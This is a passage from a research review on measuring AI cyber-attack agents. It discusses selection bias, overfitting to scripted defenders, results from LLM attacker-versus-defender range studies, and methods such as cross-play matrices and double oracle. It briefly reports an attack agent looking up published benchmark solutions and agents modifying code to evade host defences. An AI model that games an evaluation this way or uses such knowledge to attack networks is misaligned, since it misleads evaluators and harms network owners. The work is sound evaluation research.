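where σ² = s² + e², h² = s²/σ² and κ is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54. With ten runs at a 30% success rate, e is about 14.5 points. If the scaffolds are equally good, s and h² are 0 and the formula gives 22 points, close to the exact figure of 23.

If s is also 14.5 points, then h² is 1/2 and the winner's measured lead over the average scaffold is about 32 points, half of which is real. The developers were right to pick the winner, but reporting its measured score would overstate its performance.

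Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

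Established tuning tools also overstate their gains. When GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, started from an already good prompt and used 16 questions for selection, it reported a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang didn't test agents that act over many steps, but they expect random variation between such agents' runs to make the overstatement larger.

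*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tuned score could describe either how well the winning version did on the data used to choose it, or how well the whole procedure of tuning and then using the winner would do on new data. In the paper's tests on mathematics and law questions, the winner's score was 1 to 3 points too high on average, measured against a reference based on the paper's own method. That error was large enough to matter where tuning had little effect. In one set of 44 comparisons, judging by the winner's score gave the right answer about whether tuning had helped only 21 times.

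An attack agent's score with the best scaffold on one range doesn't measure how well an attacker would do by running the same tuning procedure on a new network with a new defender.

### Telling luck from fit

Selection noise and fit to a defender can produce the same score, but further tests can distinguish them. Suppose the scaffold selected after tuning succeeds in 53% of its first runs, while an untuned scaffold succeeds in 30%. An evaluator could run the selected scaffold 100 more times against the same defender, then 100 times against a new defender that is equally hard for the untuned scaffold.

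| Reason for the 53% | First runs | New runs, same defender | New runs, new defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the selection | 53% | About 30% | About 30% |
| Fit to the defender | 53% | About 53% | About 30% |
| A better attack in general | 53% | About 53% | About 53% |

In practice, a gain usually combines luck, fit to the defender and general improvement. If the scaffold scored 53%, then 42% and then 33%, about 11 points of its 23-point lead would be luck, 9 would be fit and 3 would be general improvement. The 42% and 33% scores each have a standard error of about 5 points, so the evaluator would need more runs to be sure of the smaller parts.

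The new runs need new random seeds. If the evaluator reuses the seeds from the first test, the defender repeats the same random choices whenever the attacker makes the same moves, so a scaffold that was lucky the first time may be lucky again. Hu and Tang's loops show the danger of reusing a test, since they scored every version on the same 16 questions. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

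The comparison with a new defender does not detect the gain from taking notes between attempts, because an agent can start with no notes and learn the new script's behavior too. In the three-route game, it always succeeds within two tries, whichever route the new script guards. Its score would fall only if the defender changed between attempts or the evaluator allowed only one.

### How many attempts would a real attacker get?

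A test with one short attempt can understate the danger. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, though AISI says it ran too few attempts to estimate the rates precisely. McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models they compared on 71 CTF tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

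Real attackers also practise. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target, builds a copy of it and trains on the copy, so that many rehearsals improve the single live attempt. If the copy includes the target's automated defences, the attacker can also learn how they respond, and fitting to a script then becomes a real advantage.

Some attackers don't care which organisation they break into. If an attacker has a 20% chance against each of ten organisations, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is again 89%. The attacker needs no resets, because every target is new. But learning one defender's habits won't help against the others unless they share those habits, for example because they use the same security product.

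Retries against one live defender are worth less. A failed attempt can lead the defender to lock accounts, block addresses or watch more closely, so the attacker's chances fall from one attempt to the next. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, given that all earlier attempts failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Suppose p starts at 0.2 and halves after every failure. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then about 35%, compared with 89% if the defender forgets each attempt and p stays at 0.2. The first two attempts account for 28 of those 35 percentage points.

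Many attacks combine work the attacker can repeat in private with work on the live network. Suppose an attacker has to find a flaw in a copy of a program and then use it on the target, and each part succeeds 20% of the time. One attempt at the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. If the attacker can work on the copy ten times but gets only one try at the target, the chance of success is 0.89 × 0.2, or about 18%. An evaluator who resets everything and allows ten attempts at the whole attack would measure a success rate of about 34%.

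## How do attack scores change when the defender can respond freely?

Attack scores usually fall when a defender can respond freely, but the experiments are too small to show by how much. Part of the fall comes from changes that defenders make to the network before the attack gets going, which a script could make too. Most of the evidence on attack agents comes from one study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested a language-model attack agent on undefended networks and then added language-model defence agents to some of them.

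### The attacker on undefended ranges

The attack agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called CAI. It started with an entry point and a goal and had to discover the rest of the network itself.

The team first used two practice labs from Hack The Box, where the goal is to collect flags. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, found all five flags in the smaller lab in 77 minutes. In the larger, 15-machine lab, Opus 4.6 found 14 of 27. One run reached 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions, and the team could verify only 14 of those flags.

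On MHBench, an open-source platform with networks of up to 30 machines, the agent had 60 minutes per session. It captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks, including every flag on four of the smaller ones. On the last two ranges, which came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to military, government and enterprise clients, the team counted the machines the agent fully controlled. The agent took 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in a model of a technology company. In a military intelligence scenario that joins a healthcare provider to a government agency, it took 16 machines, including some that were not among the 15 in the plan.

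The paper summarises these results as attacker success of 41% to 100%. The 41% is the average over all eight MHBench networks, and the 100% comes from ranges where the agent succeeded completely. The spread therefore mostly reflects differences in the ranges' size and difficulty.

### Three placements for a defence agent

The defence agents could read logs and choose their own response, such as adding firewall rules, changing passwords, isolating a machine or setting up decoys. On MHBench, the team tried three placements. The chokepoint placement had one agent protecting a single machine on an important path. The per-machine placement gave every machine its own agent, and these agents did not coordinate. The central placement gave one agent full control of all the machines.

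On the two CYBER RANGES scenarios, a team of defence agents received the network plan, the administrators' passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers.

| Range and placement | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
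|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, chokepoint | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, per-machine or central | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, chokepoint (three positions) | 20 of 30 flags | 18, 20 and 21 | 18, 20 and 20 |
| 30 machines, per-machine or central | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 6 and 11 of 13 machines, in two sessions | 6 | 11 |
| Military intelligence | 16 machines, after about 48 hours | 0 | 0 |

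According to the paper, defence agents cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines the attacker took from the technology company with a defender, divided by the 11 it took without one. That range leaves out the chokepoint results, where the attacker kept at least two thirds of its undefended score, and the technology company under alias2-mini, where it lost nothing. The paper also says attacker success fell from 100% to 0% on both MHBench networks. This is true of the smaller network, but on the larger one the attacker started at 67% (20 of 30 flags).

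### Hardening before the attack

The zeros on MHBench came from hardening, meaning changes that make a network harder for any attacker to break into. The defence agents limited remote logins, closed network ports and removed excess privileges. Alias2-mini took 3 to 5 minutes to make its first round of changes, and Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15. Without a defender, the attacker took 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the smaller network and 22 minutes on the larger one, so the defenders had already changed the network before the attacker would have scored.

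On the 30-machine network, the defenders' firewalls blocked traffic by default and left every server unreachable. This kept attackers from capturing flags but also made the servers useless to customers. The defenders had instructions to keep services running, but the team did not score whether they did. CyberBattleSim's random defender also lowered attack scores by breaking the network.

The central Opus 4.6 agent cost $1.31 in model fees on this network, and 30 separate agents cost $63 for the same score of zero. A script with a single rule to block all incoming traffic at the start would presumably have achieved that score without any model fees. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not compare their agents with a scripted defender, so we can't tell from their results how much the freedom to respond added.

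Protecting a single machine did little. On the smaller network, the attacker got in through a second web server with the same flaw as the protected one. Against the Opus 4.6 defender, it captured its first flag after 53 minutes and had four when the session ended 7 minutes later, so it might have captured more in a longer session.

On the larger network, only one defender position saved any flags. The defender there locked everyone, including itself, out of its own machine, which kept the attacker from capturing two flags. The paper reports that this defender prevented the capture of 40% of the flags, although the attacker missed 33% with no defender present.

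### Response during the attack

The technology company is a better test of response because the attacker and defender interacted for hours. The Opus 4.6 defender changed all the passwords in the company's central account system and blocked the attacker's address after thousands of failed logins. But it left the monitoring system's factory passwords unchanged, and that system had recorded the commands the defender used in its response, including a new administrator password. The attacker read the password there and used it to take over the account system.

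Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that this defence tripled the time to compromise, from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, and cut the number of captured machines from 11 to 6. However, the longer time is the length of the whole session, and the paper dates the takeover of the account system to hour 4.5. The baseline is also the attacker's better result from two undefended sessions. In the other, some workstations crashed, and the attacker captured 6 machines in about 5 hours, the same number as under defence.

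The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while the Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours. The paper calls this ten times faster, although these figures give a factor of six. Unlike Opus 4.6, alias2-mini also removed malicious software left by the scenario's earlier intruder. But it changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker captured 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost exactly as it had without a defender.

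The study's clearest example of a defender responding to an attack comes from the military scenario, where the Opus 4.6 defender also prepared beforehand. During its 30-minute head start, it removed malicious software and added 17 firewall rules. Once the attack began, it detected the attacker's scans within 32 minutes and blocked their source 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block and captured nothing.

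The second defended session makes this success harder to interpret. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker, yet the attacker captured nothing in 4 hours 39 minutes. The paper attributes this mainly to the scenario's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Because the defender was ineffective, the session serves as an accidental control, showing that the attacker could fail for hours with hardly any opposition.

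The undefended attack also took much longer. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture 16 machines, while both defended sessions lasted less than 7 hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, it captured only three machines. Comparing sessions of similar length would therefore give 3 machines undefended and 0 defended, rather than the paper's 16 and 0.

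### How much can single sessions show?

The team ran each of the four defended conditions on CYBER RANGES once. It gives no number of runs for the MHBench results. By the formula for plain retries, the largest success rate p per session for which n failures in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one failed session, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is 95%, so a single zero rules out almost nothing. Ten failures in a row would lower the limit to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. The paper states that the variation between runs calls for statistical evaluation. The MHBench zeros are somewhat stronger evidence, because two models and two placements produced the same result on both networks.

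The attacker was also less prepared than the defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested three attacker designs on the undefended scenarios: a single agent, an agent with independent helpers, and a team of agents that shared messages. They then chose the team for the defended sessions. A design that works well on a passive network may do poorly against a defender who watches for activity, particularly if several agents acting at once raise more alerts.

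The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the paper concludes that its results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. Tuning an attacker against these defenders might raise its score considerably, but some of that gain could be overfitting to one model with one set of instructions.

Six of the paper's nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which publishes the CAI scaffold under a partly proprietary licence, and the other three work for CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests, but its conclusions, that static ranges are losing their value and that a small model can defend well, would help sell ranges with defence agents. The detailed results tables do show where the summary overstates the findings.

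### Can an attacker learn a defender that improvises?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers can't work out a language model's responses in advance, because the model chooses them partly at random. A randomised script also chooses at random, yet an attacker can still learn how likely each response is. A language-model defender adapts during a session, but if a reset restores the same model with the same instructions and no memory, the defender starts every session the same.

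A defender that can respond freely is much harder to learn than a script, because its next action can depend on everything it has seen. The attacker's state would have to include the whole history of the session. If the defender's observation takes one of ten values at each step, there are 100,000 possible histories after five steps and ten billion after ten. No attacker could try them all, but it wouldn't need to if the defender responded to most of them in much the same way. On MHBench, both models hardened the machines in similar ways within minutes, regardless of the attack. An attacker that learned this could, for example, skip scouting and try to gain a foothold quickly.

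A defender that reacts to every move can still be completely predictable. In the three-route game, suppose a guard always protects the route the attacker used last. An attacker that always takes route 2 succeeds at most once, while one that rotates through the routes succeeds on every attack after the first. The table shows the average scores after the first attack.

| Attacker | Guard always on route 1 | Random guard | Guard on the last route attacked |
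|---|---|---|---|
| Always route 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Routes 1, 2 and 3 in rotation | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Any route, equal chances | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The guard in the last column adapts to the attacker, but only by a fixed rule. Replacing the script with this guard reverses the ranking of the first two attackers, but it doesn't show which would do better against a person. A person would probably notice the rotation after a few rounds and wait on the next route.

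Defence agents that improve over time cause a different problem. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, ranges with AI defenders will stay useful because better models strengthen both sides. But if the defender improves whenever the attacker does, a steady score can hide a large rise in the attacker's ability. To compare this year's attacker with last year's, an evaluator again needs a defender that doesn't change.

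### A contest with a penalty for downtime

An earlier contest between AI agents did score whether defenders kept their services running. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on a Hack The Box platform. Each team had one agent defending its own copy of the same vulnerable machine and another attacking the opponent's copy. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

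The defence agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 cases (54.3%). Only 11 cases (23.9%) combined a patch with full availability, and only 7 (15.2%) also had no intrusion. Many agents broke something while fixing something else, for instance by changing login settings that were not vulnerable. Under this scoring, cutting off every server would have greatly lowered the MHBench defenders' results.

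The attack agents gained access to the opponent's machine in 13 of 46 cases (28.3%). They obtained an ordinary user's flag in 6 cases and full control in one. Balassone and colleagues found that the access rate differed significantly from the patching rate, but not once defence also required full availability. They take this as evidence against a general advantage for AI attackers. The comparison is hard to interpret because breaking in and patching are different tasks, and equal percentages need not mean equal skill.

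The contest had no undefended machines, so it can't show how much the defence lowered attack scores, but the individual matches allow a rougher comparison. Attackers gained access in 8 of 25 cases (32%) when the opposing team patched a flaw and in 5 of 21 cases (24%) when it did not. Patching is unlikely to have made break-ins easier. An obvious flaw is easier for both teams to find, and some patches may have come after the break-in. But 16 of the 33 failed attacks were against teams that had patched nothing, so many attackers probably failed because they lacked time or skill.

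Results also varied a great deal between matches. Four machines came up twice, and on two of them, one team gained access in the first match but neither did in the second, although the same model played every role. People also redirected agents that were stuck. Hack The Box has since discontinued the platform, so nobody can repeat the contest as it was.

### What people do that scripts don't

A person who sees an alert can ask what the attacker is trying to reach and look for evidence elsewhere, while a script such as Restore only cleans the machine that raised the alert. The Opus 4.6 defender behaved more like a person when it connected thousands of alerts to one source and blocked that source on several machines. This kind of reasoning can also lead to wrong guesses, as when Alias2-mini prepared for attacks on Windows machines inside the military network while the attacker used Linux tools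 against the network's outer edge.

Human defenders also remember earlier attacks after the range is reset, so a person who has stopped one attack will recognise the next. To give an attack agent ten attempts against people who had never seen it, an evaluator would need ten defenders. At eight hours per session, that is 80 hours of skilled work for one agent.

Third, people can set traps. A script places decoys by rule, while a person can put one where this attacker is likely to look. A person can also leave a captured machine alone to watch what the intruder does. An evaluator who counts captured machines would then give the attacker a higher score, even though its position had become worse.

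Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges with 156 internal machines in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, some with decoy machines and defences on individual hosts. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 with the Codex scaffold, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. Some agents altered their attack code to get past the defences, but agents also walked into decoys and left signs that could alert a defender. Liu and colleagues think realistic ranges should include obstacles such as antivirus software or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

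Unlike a script, a person gets tired and misses things. Even a rested team can rarely examine every alert, as McDonald observes. People also differ from one another. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), ten professionals searched a university network of about 8,000 machines for weaknesses. Most found the same two weaknesses, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. If defenders vary as much, an attacker's score against one person is a poor predictor of its score against another.

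That study also ran AI agents on the live network, and one of them, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A member of the university's IT staff monitored the network during the agents' runs, but only to guard against damage. Participants earned points for the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses they reported, and none for staying unnoticed. The result is therefore evidence that AI agents can find weaknesses in a real network, but only weak evidence of how they would fare against people trying to stop them.

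Learning also matters for attackers. *A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023) compared two simulated attackers, one that followed an efficient but deterministic plan and one that used a model of how people make decisions from experience. The results suggest that the human-like attacker can be harder to defend against, even though the other was designed to be optimal. This fits Wolk and colleagues' explanation that defenders can anticipate B-line because it follows a fixed path. By the same reasoning, a practised attacker could find a fixed defender with strong rules easier to beat than a weaker one that learns, but the simulation doesn't test that.

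### In which direction is a scripted score wrong?

An attacker's score against a script is too high if the attacker has learned the script's habits, but it can also be too low, because a human defender may get tired or distracted and miss alerts that a script would act on. In CAGE 4, a quiet scan raises an alert 25% of the time. An attacker that makes ten such scans has a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of raising no alert, so a script that acts on every alert will almost always respond. If a person has time to examine only one alert in five, chosen at random, each scan has a 5% chance of drawing attention, and the attacker has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of making all ten unnoticed.

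A human defender may do more with one alert than a scripted defender does with all of them. Suppose an attacker captures one new machine every hour for eight hours. The script wipes each machine an hour after its capture, so the attacker always holds exactly one. The human has a 20% chance each hour of noticing the attack, and once they notice it, they remove the attacker from the whole network for good.

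If the attacker's goal is to hold five machines at once, it never succeeds against the script. Against the person, it has to go unnoticed for five hours, so it succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the goal is to be in the network at the end of the day, it always succeeds against the script but only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸) against the person. The script is harder to beat than the person for the first goal and easier for the second, although the attacker hasn't learned anything about either defender.

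These results depend on the attacker's preparation. An attacker that knows the script waits an hour could capture machines faster and hold five of them before the first wipe, which would make the script easier than the person for both goals. For an agent that has never met the script, the script's tireless response may be the larger source of error, so the agent's score could understate what it would do to an overworked team. With practice against the script, the same agent's score could become too high without any improvement in its ability to deal with people.

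## How can an evaluator detect and limit overfitting to the defender?

An evaluator can detect overfitting by testing an attack agent against defenders it has not faced before. The easiest way is to run it against another script, and the most demanding is to have people defend the network. Most published examples test defence agents, so they illustrate the methods but don't measure how much attack agents overfit.

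### Held-out scripts

An evaluator uses a held-out defender only for the final test, never for training or tuning. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 80% of runs against the script it practised on and in 35% against a held-out script. The held-out script may be harder, so the evaluator also needs a reference attacker that has not encountered either script. If the reference attacker scores 40% against both, practice raised the first attacker's success rate by 40 percentage points against the familiar script and lowered it by 5 against the new one.

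CAGE 2 had no held-out attackers. Contestants could train their defence agents against B-line and Meander, and *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes a standard evaluation that uses the same two. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) held out a scripted attacker, NSARed, in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*. They trained defence agents against attack agents that were learning at the same time, and these defenders also did well against NSARed. They suggest that training against learning opponents works better than training against scripts, but they did not train a defender against a script for comparison.

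A set of held-out scripts can miss a serious weakness if none of them exploits it. Rice and colleagues ran the graph defender KEEP against eight scripted attackers from the *Trident* framework. Seven of them did less damage than CAGE 4's default attacker, and KEEP's scores ranged from −98.52 to −205.66, compared with −187.32 against the default. An evaluator with only these eight would have called KEEP robust, but the hand-written attacker Wrecker pushed its score below −1,100. Similarly, eight held-out defenders that all clean up after alerts would not show that an attack agent fails against decoys. The held-out scripts should differ from the practice script in behaviors an attacker can learn, such as the timing of checks, their order and the response to an alert.

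The test also needs enough episodes to average out the variation in scores. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested their defence agents against five scripted attackers but played only two episodes per setting. Rice and colleagues report that KEEP's score against the default attacker has a standard deviation of 49 to 83 points between episodes. With that much variation, an average over two episodes would have a standard error of 35 to 59 points, compared with 5 to 8 points over 100 episodes.

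A held-out defender gives a fair test only once, because developers who see the result, change the agent and test again are tuning against that defender. They can avoid this by using one held-out defender to choose between versions and another only for the final test. The evaluator should choose the final defender before seeing any scores, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most flattering result.

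### Randomised rules

An evaluator can vary the settings of an existing script instead of writing new ones. Suppose a script checks the network after every ten attacker actions, and an attacker has learned a routine that needs nine undisturbed actions on each machine. The routine always works against this script. If the evaluator draws the interval at random from 5 to 14 at the start of each episode, the routine fits between checks in only 60% of episodes.

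The evaluator can also vary other settings, such as the chance of detecting an intruder, the placement of decoys and the order in which the two sides move. The evaluator should report the score for each setting as well as the average. An average of 60% could come from an attacker that succeeds 60% of the time at every interval, or from one that always succeeds at long intervals and never at short ones.

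Randomising the settings tests whether an attacker depends on an exact number, but not whether it depends on the rule itself. An attacker that has learned to finish within five actions will beat every interval in the example, but it may fail against a defender that watches continuously. Testing outside the practised range, such as with intervals of 2 to 4, is stricter, although the script may then be harder for every attacker.

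Developers can also use random settings in training to limit overfitting. Rice and colleagues found a related problem on the defence side, where the program that trains KEEP started every training episode from the same network layout. In one pair of training runs, the defender trained on a single layout led the one trained on fresh layouts by 18 to 48 points at all four intermediate checkpoints, but finished 70 points behind. One pair of runs can't establish that fresh layouts are better, but it shows how an early comparison could have favoured the wrong method.

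### A cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix pairs every attacker with every defender. In the following invented example, three attackers each trained against one of three defenders, and the entries are success rates.

| Attacker | Against defender A | Against defender B | Against defender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | **0.90** | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Trained on B | 0.30 | **0.85** | 0.40 |
| Trained on C | 0.40 | 0.25 | **0.80** |

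The matched scores, in bold, average 0.85, and the six unmatched scores average 0.33. The proportional loss is the share of the matched score that disappears when attackers meet a defender they didn't train on:

(0.85 − 0.33) / 0.85 = 0.61

An attacker in this example therefore loses 61% of its score on average. Differences in difficulty between the defenders can't explain the gap, because each defender counts equally in the matched and unmatched averages. A defender that is hard for every attacker lowers both averages alike, and so does an attacker that is weak against every defender.

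With 100 episodes per pair, the matrix takes 900 episodes, and chance variation between episodes would give the 52-point gap a standard error of only about 3 points. That error doesn't include variation between training runs, because each row describes only one trained attacker. Another attacker trained the same way might transfer better or worse, so the evaluator should train several per defender.

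The measure comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, who studied overfitting between agents that learn together. They trained pairs of agents in simple games on a grid, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then paired agents from different runs. If D is the average score of partners that trained together and O the average score of agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

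R = (D − O) / D

In a game of laser tag on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%, although the agents had trained under identical conditions apart from the seed. On two larger maps, where the agents could see less, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. In an apple-collecting game and a pathfinding game, the losses were 0.3% and 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the agents in these two games didn't need to coordinate. Training with an opponent therefore doesn't always lead to overfitting to it.

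These percentages aren't comparable with the 61% in the invented example, because each of Lanctot and colleagues' entries adds up the rewards of two players, both of which had learned. The formula also assumes that rewards are not negative, so it works for attack agents' success rates but not for CAGE scores. For the two specialist defenders in MiniCAGE, the matched scores average −40.0 and the unmatched ones −91.6, so an evaluator can report a loss of 52 points but not a meaningful percentage.

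Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents against mixtures of earlier policies, which reduced the loss to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on the three laser-tag maps. The matched score dropped slightly on two maps, from 30.44 to 28.20 and from 20.15 to 18.72, and rose on the third. The unmatched score rose on all three, from 5.71 to 15.90 on the map with the largest loss. The mixed defender in MiniCAGE lost more performance against the opponents that the specialists had trained on.

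A low loss in the matrix doesn't prove that an attacker will do well against defenders outside it. If defenders A, B and C all restore machines only after an alert, an attacker trained on any one of them can learn to exploit that delay and do well against all three.

### A defender trained against the finished attacker

The evaluator can also search for the defender that lowers the attacker's score most, by fixing the attacker's policy and training a defender as a best response to it. The evaluator doesn't usually know the game value V*, so in practice the result is the attacker's score against this defender.

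A large drop in an attacker's success rate against a defender trained to beat it doesn't by itself show overfitting, since such a defender will find weaknesses in most attackers. Suppose an attacker trained on one script falls from 90% to 20% when it meets a defender trained against it, while an attacker trained on many defenders falls from 70% to 55% in the same test. The first attacker's larger drop suggests that training on a single script made it easier to counter. Nobody has published this comparison for attack agents.

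*Trident* tests the reverse case by developing attacks against finished defenders. On average, four CAGE 4 defenders scored 628% worse against these attacks than against the default scripted attacker, although their small losses to the default attacker inflate that percentage. Their scores against the default attacker gave little indication of how badly they could lose.

If training finds no defender that lowers the attacker's score, the attacker may be robust, or the defender may have learned badly, as the early defence agents in CyberBattleSim did. Any score a search finds is therefore only an upper limit on the attacker's worst-case score, and the exploitability computed from it is a lower limit on the true exploitability.

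Training several defenders with different algorithms strengthens the search, but reporting the attacker's lowest score introduces the same selection bias as reporting the best of ten scaffolds. The evaluator has to retest the chosen defender with new random seeds.

### The double oracle method

A defender trained against one attacker may be easy for another attacker to beat. The double oracle method deals with this by letting both sides respond in turn. It repeats these steps:

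1. Start with a small pool of policies for each side and fill in the cross-play matrix.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the matrix, which gives each side a mixture of the policies in its pool.
3. For each side, find a best response to the other side's mixture, looking beyond the pools.
4. Add any response that does better than the current mixture, and repeat until neither side finds one.

In the three-route game, suppose the attacker's pool starts with route 1 and the defender's with a guard on route 1.

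| Round | Attacker's pool | Defender's pool | Equilibrium mixture | Attacker's score | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Route 1 | Guard 1 | Only one choice each | 0 | Route 2 |
| 2 | Routes 1 and 2 | Guard 1 | Attacker takes route 2 | 1 | Guard 2 |
| 3 | Routes 1 and 2 | Guards 1 and 2 | Both sides choose evenly | 1/2 | Route 3 |
| 4 | All three | Guards 1 and 2 | Attacker takes route 3 | 1 | Guard 3 |
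| 5 | All three | All three | Both sides choose evenly | 2/3 | None |

The method ends at the game value of 2/3. An evaluator who stopped after round 4 would have recorded a perfect score for the attacker, but only because the pool had no guard for route 3. The method had to list every policy in this game before it stopped. Lanctot and colleagues note the same worst case for rock-paper-scissors, though they cite evidence that many games need fewer policies.

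For the invented matrix above, the equilibrium step assigns 28.7% of episodes to the policy trained on A, 37.8% to the one trained on B and 33.5% to the one trained on C. This mixture scores 0.505 against each of the three defenders, while any one policy used alone can fall to 0.30 or lower. If the method continued, the next defender would train against the whole mixture, so it could not rely on a habit that only one attacker has.

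The method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium of the full game only if the best responses are exact. Finding an exact best response in a cyber simulator is itself intractable, according to *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*. Reinforcement learning is therefore used to approximate one, and the approximation may be whatever policy a fixed amount of training produces. In *CyGym*, a player can act on any subset of the devices in one step, so 20 devices already give more than a million choices. If the method stops because neither side has found a better response, one may still exist.

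*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) evaluates defence agents with the double oracle method. It speeds up the best-response step by adding rewards that guide learning, and it extends the method to multiple response oracles, so that several learning methods can each propose a response. The result then depends less on whether one algorithm happens to train well, and an evaluator can compare different kinds of defence agent within one game.

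An earlier paper by one of the same co-authors, *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), reports results for a multiple-response framework from BAE Systems, a defence company. It defines a defender's exploitability as the extra payoff the attacker gets by switching from its current tactics to the best ones it can find against that defender. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2, where attackers were trained by reinforcement learning, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 (81%) in PrimAITE, another cyber gym, where a genetic algorithm searched for attacks.

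Miles describes the CAGE 2 result as a 132% reduction in exploitability and reads a value of zero or less as a sign that the attacker found no winning response. But a true best response can never do worse than the attacker's current tactics, because the attacker could keep them, so a negative value means that the new attackers were weaker than those already in the pool. The defence agent clearly became harder to beat for attackers trained this way, but its true exploitability is unknown and could be well above zero.

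Filling in the matrix takes the most compute. With 20 policies on each side and 100 episodes per pair, it requires 40,000 episodes, and adding one policy to each side requires another 4,100. The method by Lanier and colleagues simulates some pairs and predicts the scores of the rest. It chooses which pairs to simulate by multiplying how often the equilibrium uses each pair by how uncertain the predicted score is. It also picks some pairs at random, because the model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable for policies it has no data on.

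Lanier and colleagues also prove that prediction errors stop affecting either side's regret once every policy has played against all the policies in the opponent's equilibrium mixture. If n_A and n_D are the sizes of the two pools, and s_A and s_D the numbers of policies in the mixtures, this takes

n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

pairs. With pools of 20 and mixtures of 3, that is 111 pairs instead of 400. In three synthetic games, the resulting bounds on the error were four to six times tighter than the standard one. The method's guarantee covers only the equilibrium it returns, not the predicted scores elsewhere in the matrix.

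### A few runs against people

Even a large pool of defenders may not include one that behaves like a person. An evaluator can check for this with runs against human defenders, but can usually afford only a handful.

A few runs against human defenders can provide good evidence against a high score but little evidence for it. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 60% of runs against held-out scripts. If its true success rate against people were also 60%, it would have only about a 3% chance (0.4⁴) of failing four runs in a row. Four failures in four runs are therefore good evidence that the attacker does worse against people than against the scripts. Two successes in four runs, however, are compatible with any success rate between about 7% and 93%.

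The evaluator can learn more from each run by recording how far the attacker got and how long it took. Each defender should meet the attacker only once and should not know its habits in advance. The comparison also needs a reference attacker that has not practised on the script. If both attackers perform equally badly against people, the human defenders are hard to beat, and overfitting to the script isn't the reason for the poor results.

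Defence agents built on language models are a cheaper intermediate step. Castro and colleagues found that an experiment took 4,705 seconds on average when GPT-4o-mini controlled all the defenders, about 100 times longer than the 45 seconds for defenders trained by reinforcement learning. But the runs need no human experts and can continue overnight. These defenders may also behave in predictable ways, so they can't replace the check against people.

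### Faults that all defenders share

All these tests can fail if the defenders share a faulty simulator. For example, an attacker that had learned to exploit the bugs Emerson and colleagues found in CAGE 2 would also do well against every other defender in that simulator, including a human.

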